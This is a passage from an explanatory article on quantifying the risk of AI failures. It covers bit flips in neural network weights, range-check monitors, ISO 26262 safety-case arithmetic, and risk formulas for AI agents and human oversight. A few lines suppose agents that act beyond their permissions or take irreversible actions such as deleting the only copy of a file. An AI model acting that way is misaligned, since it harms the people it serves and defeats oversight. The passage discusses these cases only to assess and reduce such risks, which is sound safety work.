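Even when hardware faults occur independently, different monitors may miss the same ones. A small enough change gets past both a range check and a floating-point checksum, so multiplying their miss rates would underestimate how often both miss a fault. This error matters less than in the fog example because small changes rarely alter the network's answer.

Adding a second person doesn't necessarily help either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites an experiment in which having two people search together did not improve the detection of rare targets. If each person missed 30% of the targets independently, both would miss only 9%. Inserting short periods with many targets and telling people whether they were right did improve detection, but it also increased false alarms.

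A recent risk score for AI benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare language models, also multiplies the effects of safeguards. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 measures against them. If two measures each halve the likelihood of a problem, the score reduces it to a quarter. The true figure could be anywhere from zero, if each measure prevents a different half of the cases, to one half, if both prevent the same half. The likelihoods are expert judgements, so the score is useful for comparing benchmarks but isn't a measured probability of harm.

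### Separate estimates for each type of failure

The formula still works if engineers estimate detection, mitigation and severity separately for each type of failure, add up the results, and update the estimates after each change. In the example at the start of this section, this method gives the correct risk of 0.80 both before and after the change to the memory.

In the robot experiment, the judge accepted 431 of the untrained policy's 499 hovers below the rim (86%) and 66 of its 1,093 hovers at or above it (6%). The policy in training produced 91 low hovers and 84 high ones. At the earlier rates, the judge would have accepted 84 of these, and it accepted 86. Applying the overall miss rate of 31% would have predicted 55. The judge accepted each type at nearly the same rate as before, so only the number of failures of each type needed updating.

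But the researchers had to know that height mattered, because "hover", though a natural category for an engineer to choose, was too broad. Their original test images for this judge and camera contained only hovers above the rim. The judge accepted none of the failures in that set, so it appeared to have no weakness. In later training runs where the judge selected the data, hovers made up 81% of the failures it accepted.

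Narrower categories also need more tests. A claim of 99% detection takes 299 harmful faults per type, so ten types take almost 3,000. Engineers can inject as many bit flips as they need, but a learned system's own failures are harder to collect because they become rarer as the system improves. Guan and colleagues observed 1,592 hovers in 10,000 attempts with the untrained policy and 175 in the same number during training. At the later rate, collecting 1,592 would take about 91,000 attempts.

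Renewing the estimates requires more testing. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers have to test the controller and monitor together after every change to the controller, which is much more work than testing them separately. Developers who update their software often may not finish one assessment before the next version is ready. Strigini considers it unreasonable to treat an updated car as if it had no driving record, but asks how much the old record proves. That depends partly on how confident the developer can be that the update made the whole car safer, including the monitor.

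If separate estimates would take too much work, an engineer can apply the highest miss rate among the known failure types to all failures. In the opening example, this gives 0.10 × 0.80 × 10.9 ≈ 0.87, slightly above the true risk of 0.80. The miss rate used in the calculation then no longer depends on the mixture of failures, although the failure probability and average severity still do. The result can be far too high if the type missed most often is mild. If the monitor missed 80% of the common faults and 1% of the severe ones, the method would again give 0.87, more than ten times the true risk of 0.082. The method also doesn't account for types of failure that nobody has thought to test.

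## How does the risk figure enter a safety case?

The 2021 study of image classifiers shows that range restriction lowers the risk from bit flips, but not that the remaining risk is acceptable. Showing that would require a measured fault rate and a limit to compare the result with. ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard for electronics, provides limits. An illustrative calculation using the study's results gives a figure slightly above the strictest limit, but other plausible assumptions give figures from less than a tenth of that limit to hundreds of times the limit.

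### The argument tree of the 2021 study

Geissler and colleagues draw their safety case as a tree. Its top goal is that the system is sufficiently safe in the presence of soft errors. Below it are goals for three of the formula's four factors.

| Goal | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The system detects critical soft errors | Wrong labels and DUEs nearly always come with out-of-range values, which the range check detects. A separate check finds infinities and NaNs. |
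| The system mitigates soft errors | Range restriction makes wrong labels and DUEs much rarer. A fallback or a rerun handles the remaining DUEs. |
| The system does not make errors more severe | In the traffic-camera test, the remaining errors were on average no more severe than without protection. DUEs carry negligible risk. |

The tree also lists the conditions under which the argument holds:

- The network is a pretrained classifier with range checks, and the dataset represents its inputs.
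- A suitable independent dataset exists for setting the bounds.
- The number format has eight exponent bits.
- The simulated faults resemble real soft errors.
- A fallback or a rerun is available for uncorrectable errors.
- Someone can state the chance of a soft error.
- The end user has defined "sufficiently safe", in proportion to the overall risk.

Failure probability has no goal of its own and appears only as a condition. A reader can therefore accept all three lower goals and still reject the top one. For example, a system that stops 99% of harmful faults still fails about every four days if a harmful fault occurs every hour.

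The evidence about DUEs is also weaker than the rest, because the researchers did not test a fallback. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, notes that ISO 26262 was designed mainly for functions that are safe once they switch off, whereas an automated vehicle must keep driving. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) therefore requires its example system to keep its core function running for a certain time, such as 10 seconds, after a fault.

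### Assumptions missing from the tree

The argument also depends on assumptions that the tree leaves out. One of them, that the failure probability is constant, appears in the paper's text. An engineer could add them to the tree as follows.

| Node | Statement | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The fault rate stays constant, or the case uses the highest rate expected over the hardware's life | Beam tests, records from ageing chips |
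| Context | The system reloads its weights at a stated interval | Maintenance schedule |
| Context | Harmful faults in service have the same mix of types as those in the tests | Separate results for each type |
| Goal | Faults in the range check itself add negligible risk | Fault injection into the bounds and the checking code |
| Goal | False alarms add negligible risk | Long runs without faults |
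| Goal | Dangerous failures are rarer than a stated limit | A calculation with a measured fault rate |

The range check needs its own goal because its bounds are also stored in memory. If the top exponent bit of an upper bound of 10 flips, the bound becomes about 3 × 10⁻³⁸, and Clipper would then set nearly every healthy value in that layer to zero. If the next exponent bit flips, the bound rises to about 2 × 10²⁰ and the check misses many corrupted values. Such flips are rare because a network has far fewer bounds than weights, but the safety case should quantify how rare.

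### How ISO 26262 sets its limits

ISO 26262 assigns each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D. As Schildbach explains, engineers rate how severe the harm could be (0 to 3), how often the car is in a situation where it could occur (0 to 4) and how hard it would be for an average driver to prevent (0 to 3). If none of the ratings is zero, their sum gives the level.

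Suppose a camera system fails to recognise a pedestrian. The harm can be fatal (3), the car is often near pedestrians (4), and in a self-driving car nobody may be able to intervene (3). The sum is 10, which means ASIL D. If a driver could easily prevent the accident (1), the sum would be 8, or ASIL B.

The level then determines the targets for the hardware.

| Level | Sum of ratings | Single-point fault metric | Latent fault metric | Dangerous hardware failures |
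|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10 | At least 99% | At least 90% | Below 10 FIT |
| C | 9 | At least 97% | At least 80% | Below 100 FIT |
| B | 8 | At least 90% | At least 60% | Below 100 FIT |
| A | 7 | None | None | Sources disagree |

The latent fault targets follow *Hardware Development per ISO 26262 Part 5*. For the last column, *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (In Compliance Magazine, 2016) gives no requirement at level A and lists the level B target as a recommendation, but *Safety Assessment and Design of Dependable Cybercars* (Munir, 2017) gives 1,000 FIT for level A.

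### Percentages and rates

The metrics build on diagnostic coverage, the share of a component's faults that its safeguards detect and mitigate. *In Compliance Magazine* uses electric power steering as an example. Failures in the circuit that drives the steering motor could make the car steer by itself, and they occur at a rate of 28 FIT. A safeguard measures the current and opens a relay to cut the power if the current is implausibly high. It covers an estimated 90% of these dangerous failures, which leaves 28 × (1 − 0.90) = 2.8 FIT. The uncovered failures are called residual faults. If a component has no safeguard, its dangerous failures are called single-point faults.

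The single-point fault metric (SPFM) combines both kinds:

SPFM = 1 − (rate of single-point and residual faults) / (rate of all faults in safety-related hardware)

A latent fault does no harm alone but goes unnoticed until another fault occurs. For example, the relay may be stuck closed, which matters only when the motor circuit also fails. The latent fault metric (LFM) is the percentage of such faults that the system detects or prevents. It excludes single-point and residual faults.

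The probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF) is the rate of hardware failures that violate a safety goal, such as "no unintended steering". It adds up single-point faults, residual faults and harmful combinations involving latent faults. In the steering example, the safeguard covers 25.2 FIT of the motor circuit's failures, which cause harm only if the safeguard is broken. Suppose the relay fails at 100 FIT and nobody tests it during the car's 9,500 operating hours. The chance that it is already broken averages about 0.05%, so these combinations add only about 0.01 FIT. According to the chip maker Infineon, ISO 26262 allows an alternative to the PMHF.

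A design can have a high SPFM percentage and still have a high failure rate. In *ISO 26262 Fault Analysis in Safety Mechanisms*, Grosse, Hampton and colleagues calculated the metrics for a memory buffer with error correction. The SPFM was 90.6% for a buffer with 16 entries and 97.2% for one with 1,024. The larger buffer scores better because most of its additional hardware is protected memory. But it also has more unprotected control logic, with 17,466 possible faults compared with 658 in the smaller buffer. Across all parts, the larger buffer has about 18 times as many uncovered faults, which the PMHF would reflect.

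The metrics also depend on how carefully engineers identify harmless faults. Grosse and colleagues first assumed that every fault in the active part of the error-correction decoder could cause harm, but a closer analysis showed that only about half could. This was the main reason the smaller buffer's SPFM rose from an initial estimate of 85.4% to 90.6%.

*ACCESS* (2024) describes a tool that links a safety case to the spreadsheet that contains the failure analysis. When the spreadsheet changes, the tool recalculates the SPFM and warns developers if it has fallen below the target. Developers could handle the missing goal for dangerous failures in the same way.

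### How the metrics correspond to the four factors

| Risk formula | ISO 26262 |
|---|---|
| Failure probability | Failure rate of each component, in FIT |
| Detection and mitigation | Diagnostic coverage, which combines the two |
| Probability of loss | PMHF, per hour |
| Severity | One of three ratings that determine the ASIL and so the limit |
| No counterpart | Latent faults |

Diagnostic coverage corresponds to P_detection × P_mitigation, where P_mitigation is the probability that a detected failure is mitigated. If a monitor detects 99% of failures and the repair works on 98% of those, diagnostic coverage is 97.0%. The rate of residual faults is the failure rate × (1 − P_detection × P_mitigation). This is the exact version of the risk formula, which differs from the one printed in the 2021 study. The single-point fault metric (SPFM) does not correspond to any single factor because it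 also includes harmless faults among those covered.

The standard already uses severity to choose the limit, so an engineer who also multiplies by severity, as the formula does, counts it twice. For example, suppose failures that violate an ASIL D safety goal occur at a rate of 30 FIT. Multiplying by a severity of 0.3 gives 9, which appears to meet the limit of 10 FIT, but the limit applies to the unweighted rate of 30 FIT.

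The binary weights in the 2021 study avoid this problem if a weight of zero means the error does not violate the safety goal. For example, labelling a parked car as a pedestrian does not violate the goal "recognise pedestrians". It may violate another goal, such as "do not brake without reason", which has its own ASIL and needs its own calculation.

In *SafeGen*, Tan, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) criticise this binary division as too pessimistic for individual parts of a chip. A fault in an auxiliary counter may reach the output of its module but barely affect the main control loop. Their tool has a language model score the importance of each requirement several times, takes the median, and grades faults by the requirements they break. The grades can help engineers decide what to protect first. But they are ratings, so multiplying a failure rate by them would not give a rate that engineers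 can compare with a limit in FIT.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for AI

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, for example because they misperceive a scene. Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues (2026), in *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems*, stress that a self-driving car has to meet both standards.

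*Road vehicles* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adapts and extends both standards for AI components. It covers random hardware errors, systematic errors and inadequate outputs, so a developer has to consider a network's ordinary mistakes as well as bit flips. It also applies to AI used as a safeguard, such as the learned monitor that Geissler and colleagues built in 2023.

The document does not say how low the remaining risk must be. ISO explains that the uses of AI are too varied, and the technology is changing too fast, for detailed requirements. Developers must instead write a safety argument for each project, and the document includes an example of how to structure one. It also provides for collecting field data after the sale and re-evaluating the argument periodically. Developers could then use the fault rates they observe instead of assuming a constant rate. ISO already lists the document as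 due for revision.

### An illustrative calculation

An engineer can combine the study's results with an assumed fault rate to estimate how often bit flips in ResNet-50's weights would cause a dangerous error.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 820 megabits of weights × an assumed 100 FIT per megabit | 82,000 FIT, or 8.2 × 10⁻⁵ flips per hour |
| × 0.018, the share of flips that lead to a wrong label | 1,476 FIT |
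| × 0.41, the share of wrong labels that are dangerous | 605 FIT |
| ÷ 50, the reduction from range restriction | 12 FIT, or 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour |

The result is slightly above the 10 FIT limit for ASIL D and well below the 100 FIT limit for ASIL B and C. It is 12 times the rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour that *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists for the strictest level in aviation.

The weights can meet the ASIL D target for SPFM even though the failure rate is 60 times the limit. Before any protection, 0.018 × 0.41 = 0.7% of flips lead to a dangerous label in this calculation, so the SPFM for the weights is 99.3% if all other flips count as safe.

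The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Assumed value | Value that gives exactly 10 FIT | Other plausible values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault rate per megabit | 100 FIT | 83 FIT | 6 to 13 FIT | 0.7 to 1.6 FIT |
| Share of flips that cause a wrong label | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.017 to 0.019 | 11 to 13 FIT |
| Share of wrong labels that are dangerous | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.2 to 1 | 6 to 30 FIT |
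| Reduction from range restriction | 50 | 61 | 38 to 330 | 16 to 1.8 FIT |

The assumed values put the result so close to the limit that changing almost any of them by a fifth can reverse the conclusion. The fault rate, the one input the study did not measure, has the largest effect. The lower values of 6 and 13 FIT per megabit correspond to rates that Tyagi et al. and Agiakatsikas et al. use for on-chip circuits, but large networks usually keep their weights in DRAM. Error correction would nearly eliminate the contribution of single bit flips.

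The share of wrong labels that are dangerous is uncertain because 0.41 is an upper bound from one test. A cautious engineer might treat every wrong label as dangerous, which gives 30 FIT. The range check misses 0.3% of the flips that cause a wrong label, so even perfect repair of the other 99.7% would reduce the rate by a factor of only about 330.

Chip makers publish measurements that can replace the assumed fault rate. AMD's *SEU and Soft Error Rate Measurements* lists rates per megabit for different chip generations, which AMD provides for reference and not as a specification. Extrapolating from an older chip is risky. Narasimham, Montoya and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Trends and Bias Dependence of SRAM SER* that the error rate per bit of on-chip memory rose between 7 and 5 nanometres but was lower at 3, and that it depended exponentially on the supply voltage.

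### The weights get only part of the budget

The limit of 10 FIT also has to cover the other hardware that could violate the same safety goal. Tyagi and colleagues apply it to a whole chip and give the AI accelerator a share in proportion to its area. They estimate this share at 12% to 27% for four versions of Arm's Ethos-U55, so the accelerator's limit would be 1.2 to 2.7 FIT. (The paper prints these limits as 0.12 to 0.27 FIT, but its limits per inference match the larger figures.) If ResNet-50's weights had a limit of 1.2 FIT, their calculated rate of 12 FIT would be ten times that limit.

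All four versions of the Ethos-U55 met the targets for ASIL B and C but missed the one for ASIL D, even though the researchers counted only wrong outputs, not crashes. They assumed that error correction or parity protected the memory, so these failures came from the chip's logic, which the ResNet-50 calculation leaves out.

The usual remedy is to duplicate the entire accelerator and compare the outputs, which doubles its area. Tyagi and colleagues found that duplicating two sensitive blocks and using more robust storage circuits in two others was enough to meet ASIL D and increased the area by 38%. Moving from a 16-nanometre to a 7-nanometre process reduced the rate of wrong outputs from the blocks by a factor of 3.3 on average.

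### One flipped weight, many images

The calculation multiplies flips per hour by the chance that a single image gets a wrong label. But a flipped weight affects every image until the next reload, so the result depends on what counts as one failure.

| What counts as a failure | Rate per hour |
|---|---|
| A dangerous label, if each flip affected only one image | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| A flip that ever causes a dangerous label, in a pessimistic case | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
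| Every dangerous label, with daily reloads and 30 images per second | 0.016 |

The pessimistic case assumes that every flip in the top exponent bit eventually causes a dangerous label, even with range restriction. One flip in 32 hits that bit, so the rate is 82,000 / 32 ≈ 2,560 FIT, or about 256 times the ASIL D limit. The true rate could be much lower. The study reports that range restriction makes wrong labels about 50 times rarer, but not how many faults still cause at least one. The number of harmful faults has fallen sharply if a few faults cause most of the remaining errors, but hardly at all if nearly every fault still mislabels an occasional image.

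In the last row, each flip affects 1.3 million images on average and causes about 190 dangerous labels. Because flips are rare, the average rate is one dangerous label every 64 hours, but a car would have none for years and then many in one day.

The PMHF counts hardware failures that violate a safety goal, so an engineer has to define the violation first. Missing a pedestrian in a single video frame may not matter, because the car tracks objects over time. If the goal is never to miss a pedestrian for more than half a second, the test should count the faults that cause a longer miss.

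### Numbers from different tests

The shares of 0.018 and 0.41 come from different versions of ResNet-50. Geissler and colleagues measured 0.018 on ImageNet with flips in all 32 bits, and 0.41 on traffic-camera images with flips only in the sign and exponent bits. The choice of bits should hardly affect the 0.41, because flips in the other bits caused no wrong labels. The different network and images may matter more. The traffic network sorts images into 11 classes rather than ImageNet's 1,000, so a distorted result may be more or less likely to change the label.

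The 50-fold reduction comes from the ImageNet tests with ten simultaneous flips, but the calculation applies it to single flips. An engineer could avoid all these conversions by flipping one random bit at a time in the traffic network, with range restriction on, and counting the dangerous labels.

### Lower risk or acceptable risk?

A relative claim compares two systems, for example "range restriction lowers the risk from bit flips". An absolute claim compares one system with a limit, for example "the risk from bit flips is acceptable".

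The study provides good evidence for the relative claim. The unknown fault rate cancels out of the comparison, so the calculated risk falls about 50-fold whether the rate is 100 FIT per megabit (from 605 to 12 FIT) or 13 FIT per megabit (from 79 to 1.6 FIT). The remaining errors were no more severe on average, so severity does not offset this reduction. The claim should still state that the researchers counted wrongly labelled images, and it covers only the kinds of fault they injected.

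Geissler and colleagues conclude only that their approach reduces the overall risk. The top goal of their tree, that the system is "sufficiently safe", is an absolute claim that goes beyond this evidence. To support it, a developer would need a measured fault rate for the actual memory, a reload interval, a definition of a dangerous failure and a share of the failure budget.

Even a result below 10 FIT would not be enough to show that a system is safe. *In Compliance Magazine* warns that failure data for electronic components vary widely and that analysts tend to treat related failures as independent. It describes such an analysis as "merely a structured record of the analyst's best understanding". Schildbach sees the ISO 26262 limits as goals for the development process and considers them generally too lenient for accepting automated vehicles. He thinks systems developed under the standard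 end up far safer than the limits require.

Field experience could provide more direct evidence, but it takes an enormous amount of driving. ISO 26262 lets manufacturers rely on a component's record in earlier use instead of the full development process. According to Schildbach, the observed incident rate must then be below 1 FIT for ASIL D. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without an incident, or a million cars driving 3,000 hours each.

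## Does the method extend to a model's own mistakes and to AI agents?

In 2018, automotive engineers asked whether they could treat a network's misclassifications like hardware failures. The same arithmetic applies, but the failure probability then depends on both the model and its inputs, so the same network can have different failure probabilities in different cities. Researchers have also proposed similar formulas for AI agents, which take actions such as sending payments on their own, but nobody has validated these formulas empirically.

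### Mistakes that repeat

The failure-rate limits in ISO 26262 apply to hardware. For software, the standard requires careful development practices, such as inspecting the code and running tests that cover all of it. These practices don't suit a network whose behaviour depends on millions of weights. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) describes workshops with Swedish automotive experts that confirmed the standard largely conflicts with the nature of deep neural networks. If wrong labels counted as hardware failures, engineers could measure their rate and compare it with a limit.

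Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, describes the same division between hardware and software in aviation, and explains why a network fits neither side well. Particles hit a memory chip at random, but a trained network that has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same image. Chance enters only through the images it happens to receive. Its failure probability is therefore a sum over all possible inputs x:

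P_failure = Σₓ P(x) × wrong(x)

P(x) is how often input x occurs, and wrong(x) is 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. The result depends on both the network and the mix of inputs.

Suppose a network misses 0.1% of pedestrians in clear weather and 2% in heavy rain. Its makers sell it in two cities.

| | Dry city | Rainy city |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians it meets in clear weather | 95% | 60% |
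| Pedestrians it meets in heavy rain | 5% | 40% |
| Pedestrians it misses overall | 0.195% | 0.86% |

The network is more than four times as likely to miss a pedestrian in the rainy city, although its weights are identical. Hardware fault rates also vary with conditions such as altitude, but the rate at which particles flip bits does not depend on what is in the camera image.

### From a severity class to a limit per image

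Pai shows how to derive a network's required performance from the severity of its failures. The example is a system that warns pilots when their aircraft taxis towards a "No Entry" sign. A network looks for the sign in camera images. The derivation has four steps:

1. Safety engineers classify a missing warning as "minor", because the pilots also look out for signs and the system is only an extra layer of protection. Aviation guidance allows a minor failure once per 1,000 flight hours.
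2. A fault tree, a diagram of how failures of parts combine into a failure of the whole system, gives signs missed by the network a budget of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight.
3. An aircraft meets two such signs per flight on average, so the budget is halved to 2 × 10⁻⁴. This is in effect a limit of one missed sign in 5,000.
4. The engineers convert this limit into a limit on how often the network may miss the sign in a single image.

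The last step depends on how the system combines images. The system confirms the sign if enough of 12 consecutive images contain a detection. If misses in the 12 images are independent, the binomial distribution gives the highest miss rate that still meets the limit. The last column shows the opposite extreme, in which the network detects the sign in all 12 images or in none.

| Detections needed, out of 12 | Allowed miss rate per image, independent misses | Allowed miss rate per image, all or none |
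|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.02% |
| 6 | 12% | 0.02% |
| 9 | 2.6% | 0.02% |
| 12 | 0.0017% | 0.02% |

If one detection is enough and misses are independent, a network can miss the sign in almost half of all images and still be acceptable. But the misses are unlikely to be independent. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time and needs another 20 metres to brake. The system must be able to detect the sign from 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to detect it. Images taken so close together show the same sign in the same light, so a network that misses it in one will often miss it in the next.

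Requiring fewer detections also makes false warnings more likely, and a malfunctioning warning has its own limit of one per 1,000 flight hours.

As in ISO 26262, severity determines the limit but is not a factor in the calculation. The example covers only the warning, not the system's automatic braking. A function without a pilot as backup could fall into a higher severity class and have to meet a stricter limit.

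Even a network that meets the limit may have a dangerous weakness. If it misses one sign in 5,000, it could be missing signs occasionally in all locations, or always missing one particular sign that accounts for one in 5,000 encounters. In the second case, every aircraft that approaches that sign gets no warning.

### Estimating each situation separately

In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) argue that a single failure probability can hide such weaknesses. Their method divides the conditions a system may encounter into situations, such as "rain, strong wind, night". Two options each for rain, wind and time of day give eight situations. The data can come from shadow mode, in which a network runs in a vehicle without affecting the driving.

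For each situation, the method counts successes and failures and turns them into three numbers that add up to 1. With n observations, these are:

belief = successes / (n + 2)

disbelief = failures / (n + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (n + 2)

The 2 is the usual choice for two possible outcomes. The estimated failure probability is the disbelief plus a share of the uncertainty. That share is one half if nothing is known in advance. The following invented figures show the effect.

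| Situation | Observations | Failures | Uncertainty | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 9,998 | 9 | 0.0002 | 0.1% |
| Rainy night | 98 | 0 | 0.02 | 1% |
| Stormy night | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |

The estimate for rainy nights is higher than for dry days, even though the network made no mistakes, because 98 observations are weak evidence. Combining all the data would give a failure probability of about 0.1% with almost no uncertainty, and would hide the fact that the network had never encountered a stormy night.

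Sometimes the system cannot determine which situation it is in. If it assigns a 70% probability to rain and 30% to dry weather, the method counts 0.7 of the observation towards rain and 0.3 towards dry weather.

To get an overall figure, the method weights each situation by how often it occurs. If the vehicle moves to a rainier city, the engineer can change the weights and keep the estimates for each situation. Herd and colleagues tried the method on an object detector and a set of driving images, and reported that it revealed weaknesses and missing data that a single failure probability did not show.

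The method assumes that the failure probability is roughly constant within each situation, so a category that is too broad can still hide a weakness, as "hover" did in the robot experiment. The number of situations also grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with two options each give 1,024 situations. Showing a failure probability below 1% in each would take 299 observations without a failure, or about 306,000 in total.

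Finally, the method calculates the probability of a combination of conditions by multiplying their separate probabilities, which treats them as independent. If it rains 20% of the time and a strong wind blows 20% of the time, the method gives a 4% probability of both together. If strong winds occur only when it rains, the true figure is 20%, and the overall estimate gives the combination a fifth of the weight it should have.

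### A formula for automated decisions

For systems that act on their own decisions, Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose a formula with three factors:

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

F is a failure, H is harm, S is the severity of that harm and A is the level of automation, from 0 to 1. P(H | F, A) is the chance that a failure leads to harm at that level of automation. It replaces detection and mitigation in the hardware formula. E[S | H] is the average severity of the failures that cause harm, so it excludes those that the safeguards stop.

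The proof takes three steps. Without harm there is no loss, so the expected loss is P(H) × E[S | H]. Harm can follow either a failure or correct operation:

P(H) = P(F | A) × P(H | F, A) + P(no F | A) × P(H | no F, A)

Srivastava and Sah assume that harm never occurs without a failure, which removes the second term. They also assume that the failure probability does not depend on the level of automation, so P(F | A) becomes P(F).

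In the example, a bank uses AI to decide on 1,000 loan applications a month. The system fails on 3% of them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000 on average.

| | High automation | Low automation |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that cause harm | 85% | 15% |
| Expected loss per application | $1,275 | $225 |
| Expected loss per month | $1,275,000 | $225,000 |

Human reviewers would save the bank $1,050,000 a month, so paying them $100,000 would be worthwhile. This comparison uses a 3% failure rate in both columns. If more careful testing halved the highly automated system's failure rate, the saving would fall to $412,500. If less careful testing doubled the rate, the saving would rise to $2,325,000.

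Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that automation could raise or lower the failure rate. The assumption that the rate stays the same is especially doubtful for agents, because an agent's actions change what it encounters next. An agent that deletes a file by mistake then has to work without it, which would not happen if a person had approved each step. A failure rate measured while the model only makes suggestions may therefore not apply once it acts alone.

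They also prove that P(H | F, A) equals the chance that the system carries out a faulty decision. An organisation can influence this chance, for example by making it easier for staff to stop the system. But the proof assumes that every faulty decision the system carries out causes harm. Many cause no harm, just as most bit flips never change a network's output.

### Can one disaster reveal a failure probability?

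To illustrate the formula, Srivastava and Sah apply it to Knight Capital, a US trading firm. On 1 August 2012, the firm installed new software that accidentally reactivated old code. The software lost $440 million in 45 minutes before staff stopped it. Srivastava and Sah set the chance of harm after a failure at 0.9 and the severity at $500 million, their estimate of the most the firm could have lost:

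$440 million ≈ P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million

This gives P(F) ≈ 0.98, which they interpret as near-certain failure each time the firm installs software.

The calculation is wrong because it treats the loss from one event as the average loss over all events. By the same reasoning, a fire that did $440,000 of damage to a $500,000 house would show that the house had been almost certain to burn down. The $440 million measures how severe the failure was, not how likely it had been, and the loss could have been just as large if only one installation in 1,000 failed.

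The formula also requires the average severity of harmful failures, and the only figure available is the actual loss, $440 million. Using that instead of $500 million gives P(F) ≈ 1.11, which is impossible for a probability. Even a failure probability of 0.98 would mean an 88% chance of a disaster at each installation, so a firm that updated its software ten times would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of avoiding disaster altogether.

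Estimating the failure probability, P(F), requires knowing how many installations went well. One failure in 100 installations would suggest a probability of about 1%, with a 95% interval from 0.03% to 5.4%.

The mistake affects the advice that follows from the formula. Srivastava and Sah assume that better oversight would reduce the chance of harm after a failure from 0.9 to 0.15. The relative reduction in risk is 83% whatever the failure probability, but the absolute reduction depends on that probability.

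| Failure probability per installation | Expected loss before | Expected loss after | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | $441 million | $73.5 million | $367.5 million |
| 0.01 | $4.5 million | $750,000 | $3.75 million |
| 0.001 | $450,000 | $75,000 | $375,000 |

The estimated cost of oversight is $1 million to $5 million a year. For a firm with one such installation a year, oversight is clearly worth the cost in the first row and too expensive in the third, while the second row is uncertain. The 0.15 figure is also an assumption.

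Srivastava and Sah leave empirical validation to future work. They estimate that it would require data on more than 500 incidents, including at least 75 at low levels of automation, and on how many systems were in use.

### Evaluating the whole configured system

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, drops the assumption that failures are independent of automation. R-BED is a framework for deciding whether an organisation may use an AI system. Its formula has the same three factors:

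Expected loss from failures = chance of a failure × chance that the failure causes harm × average severity of that harm

All three factors now depend on the whole configured system, which includes the model, its instructions, tools, permissions and safeguards, and the setting it works in. If a company allows a refund agent to make larger payments, it has to reconsider how often the agent fails, how often those failures cause harm and how much they cost.

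Each factor needs its own evidence. The failure probability must be measured in tests on realistic requests. To measure the chance that a failure causes harm, testers deliberately trigger failures and count how many get past the safeguards, much as hardware engineers inject bit flips. In one of Srivastava's invented examples, 12 of 40 failures (30%) cause harm without a safeguard and 1 of 80 (1.25%) with it, a 96% reduction in the raw rate. A cautious comparison uses the lower end of the confidence interval for the rate without the safeguard and the upper end for the rate with it, which supports a reduction of only 59%.

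R-BED also covers harm without a failure, which the earlier formula excluded. A refund agent may correctly apply an unfair rule, or a thief may use it to turn stolen card details into cash. Srivastava calculates these losses separately:

Loss from intended behaviour = P(harmful behaviour) × average severity

Loss from misuse = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt) × average severity

The chance that someone attempts misuse changes as people respond to the system and its safeguards. If the same event could count as both a failure and misuse, adding the two losses gives an upper bound on the total loss.

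The framework sorts its evidence into 13 categories but does not combine them into an overall score. Srivastava uses the formula only for harm of measurable size, such as lost money or hours of outage, and assesses other harms, such as damage to a company's reputation, separately. A low expected loss cannot justify a harm that the organisation has prohibited. Systems that could cause severe or irreversible harm also need a separate analysis of a bad but plausible scenario.

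The record marks each claim about the system as supported, refuted, unresolved or not applicable. An unresolved claim does not count as safe. The record also lists which parts of the system each piece of evidence depends on. A major update to the model invalidates any evidence that depends critically on the model, and the claim becomes unresolved until someone tests it again. This rule prevents an organisation from combining a new failure rate with an old detection rate, which can hide most of the risk when a monitor's coverage has changed. The rules do not yet cover a long series of small updates that add up to a large one.

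Testers check each step an agent takes as well as its final answer, because an agent can reach the right result by doing something it had no permission to do. Sixty test runs without a violation are still consistent with a violation rate of up to 6%. Human approval counts as a safeguard only if reviewers catch planted errors under a realistic workload and can stop the action.

R-BED avoids several errors of the simpler formula, but it has not been validated empirically either. Srivastava demonstrates it on an invented refund agent and lists seven hypotheses for others to test. A system with a complete record can still be unsafe if the tests were poor.

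### Many agents that share one model

Companies often run many agents on the same model. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day. On average, one agent fails per day, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, more than five agents fail on the same day only about once in five years. If all the agents fail on the same inputs and receive them on the same day, all 1,000 fail at once every 1,000 days on average.

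In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) study this problem in finance. They adapt a formula that banks use for loan losses, multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius", a measure of how far the harm spreads. They show mathematically that adding agents does not reduce the risk from a shared model, whereas spreading loans over many unrelated borrowers does reduce a bank's risk.

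They also conclude that monitoring cannot reduce the risk from irreversible actions, because they assume no review can intercept such an action in time. A monitor that detects a wrong payment an hour later may help if the bank can reverse it, but not if the agent has deleted the only copy of a file. The only way to reduce the risk of such a deletion is to make it less likely or impossible. They use illustrative numbers and describe calibrating the model to real data as an open problem.

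### Why it matters which factor is small

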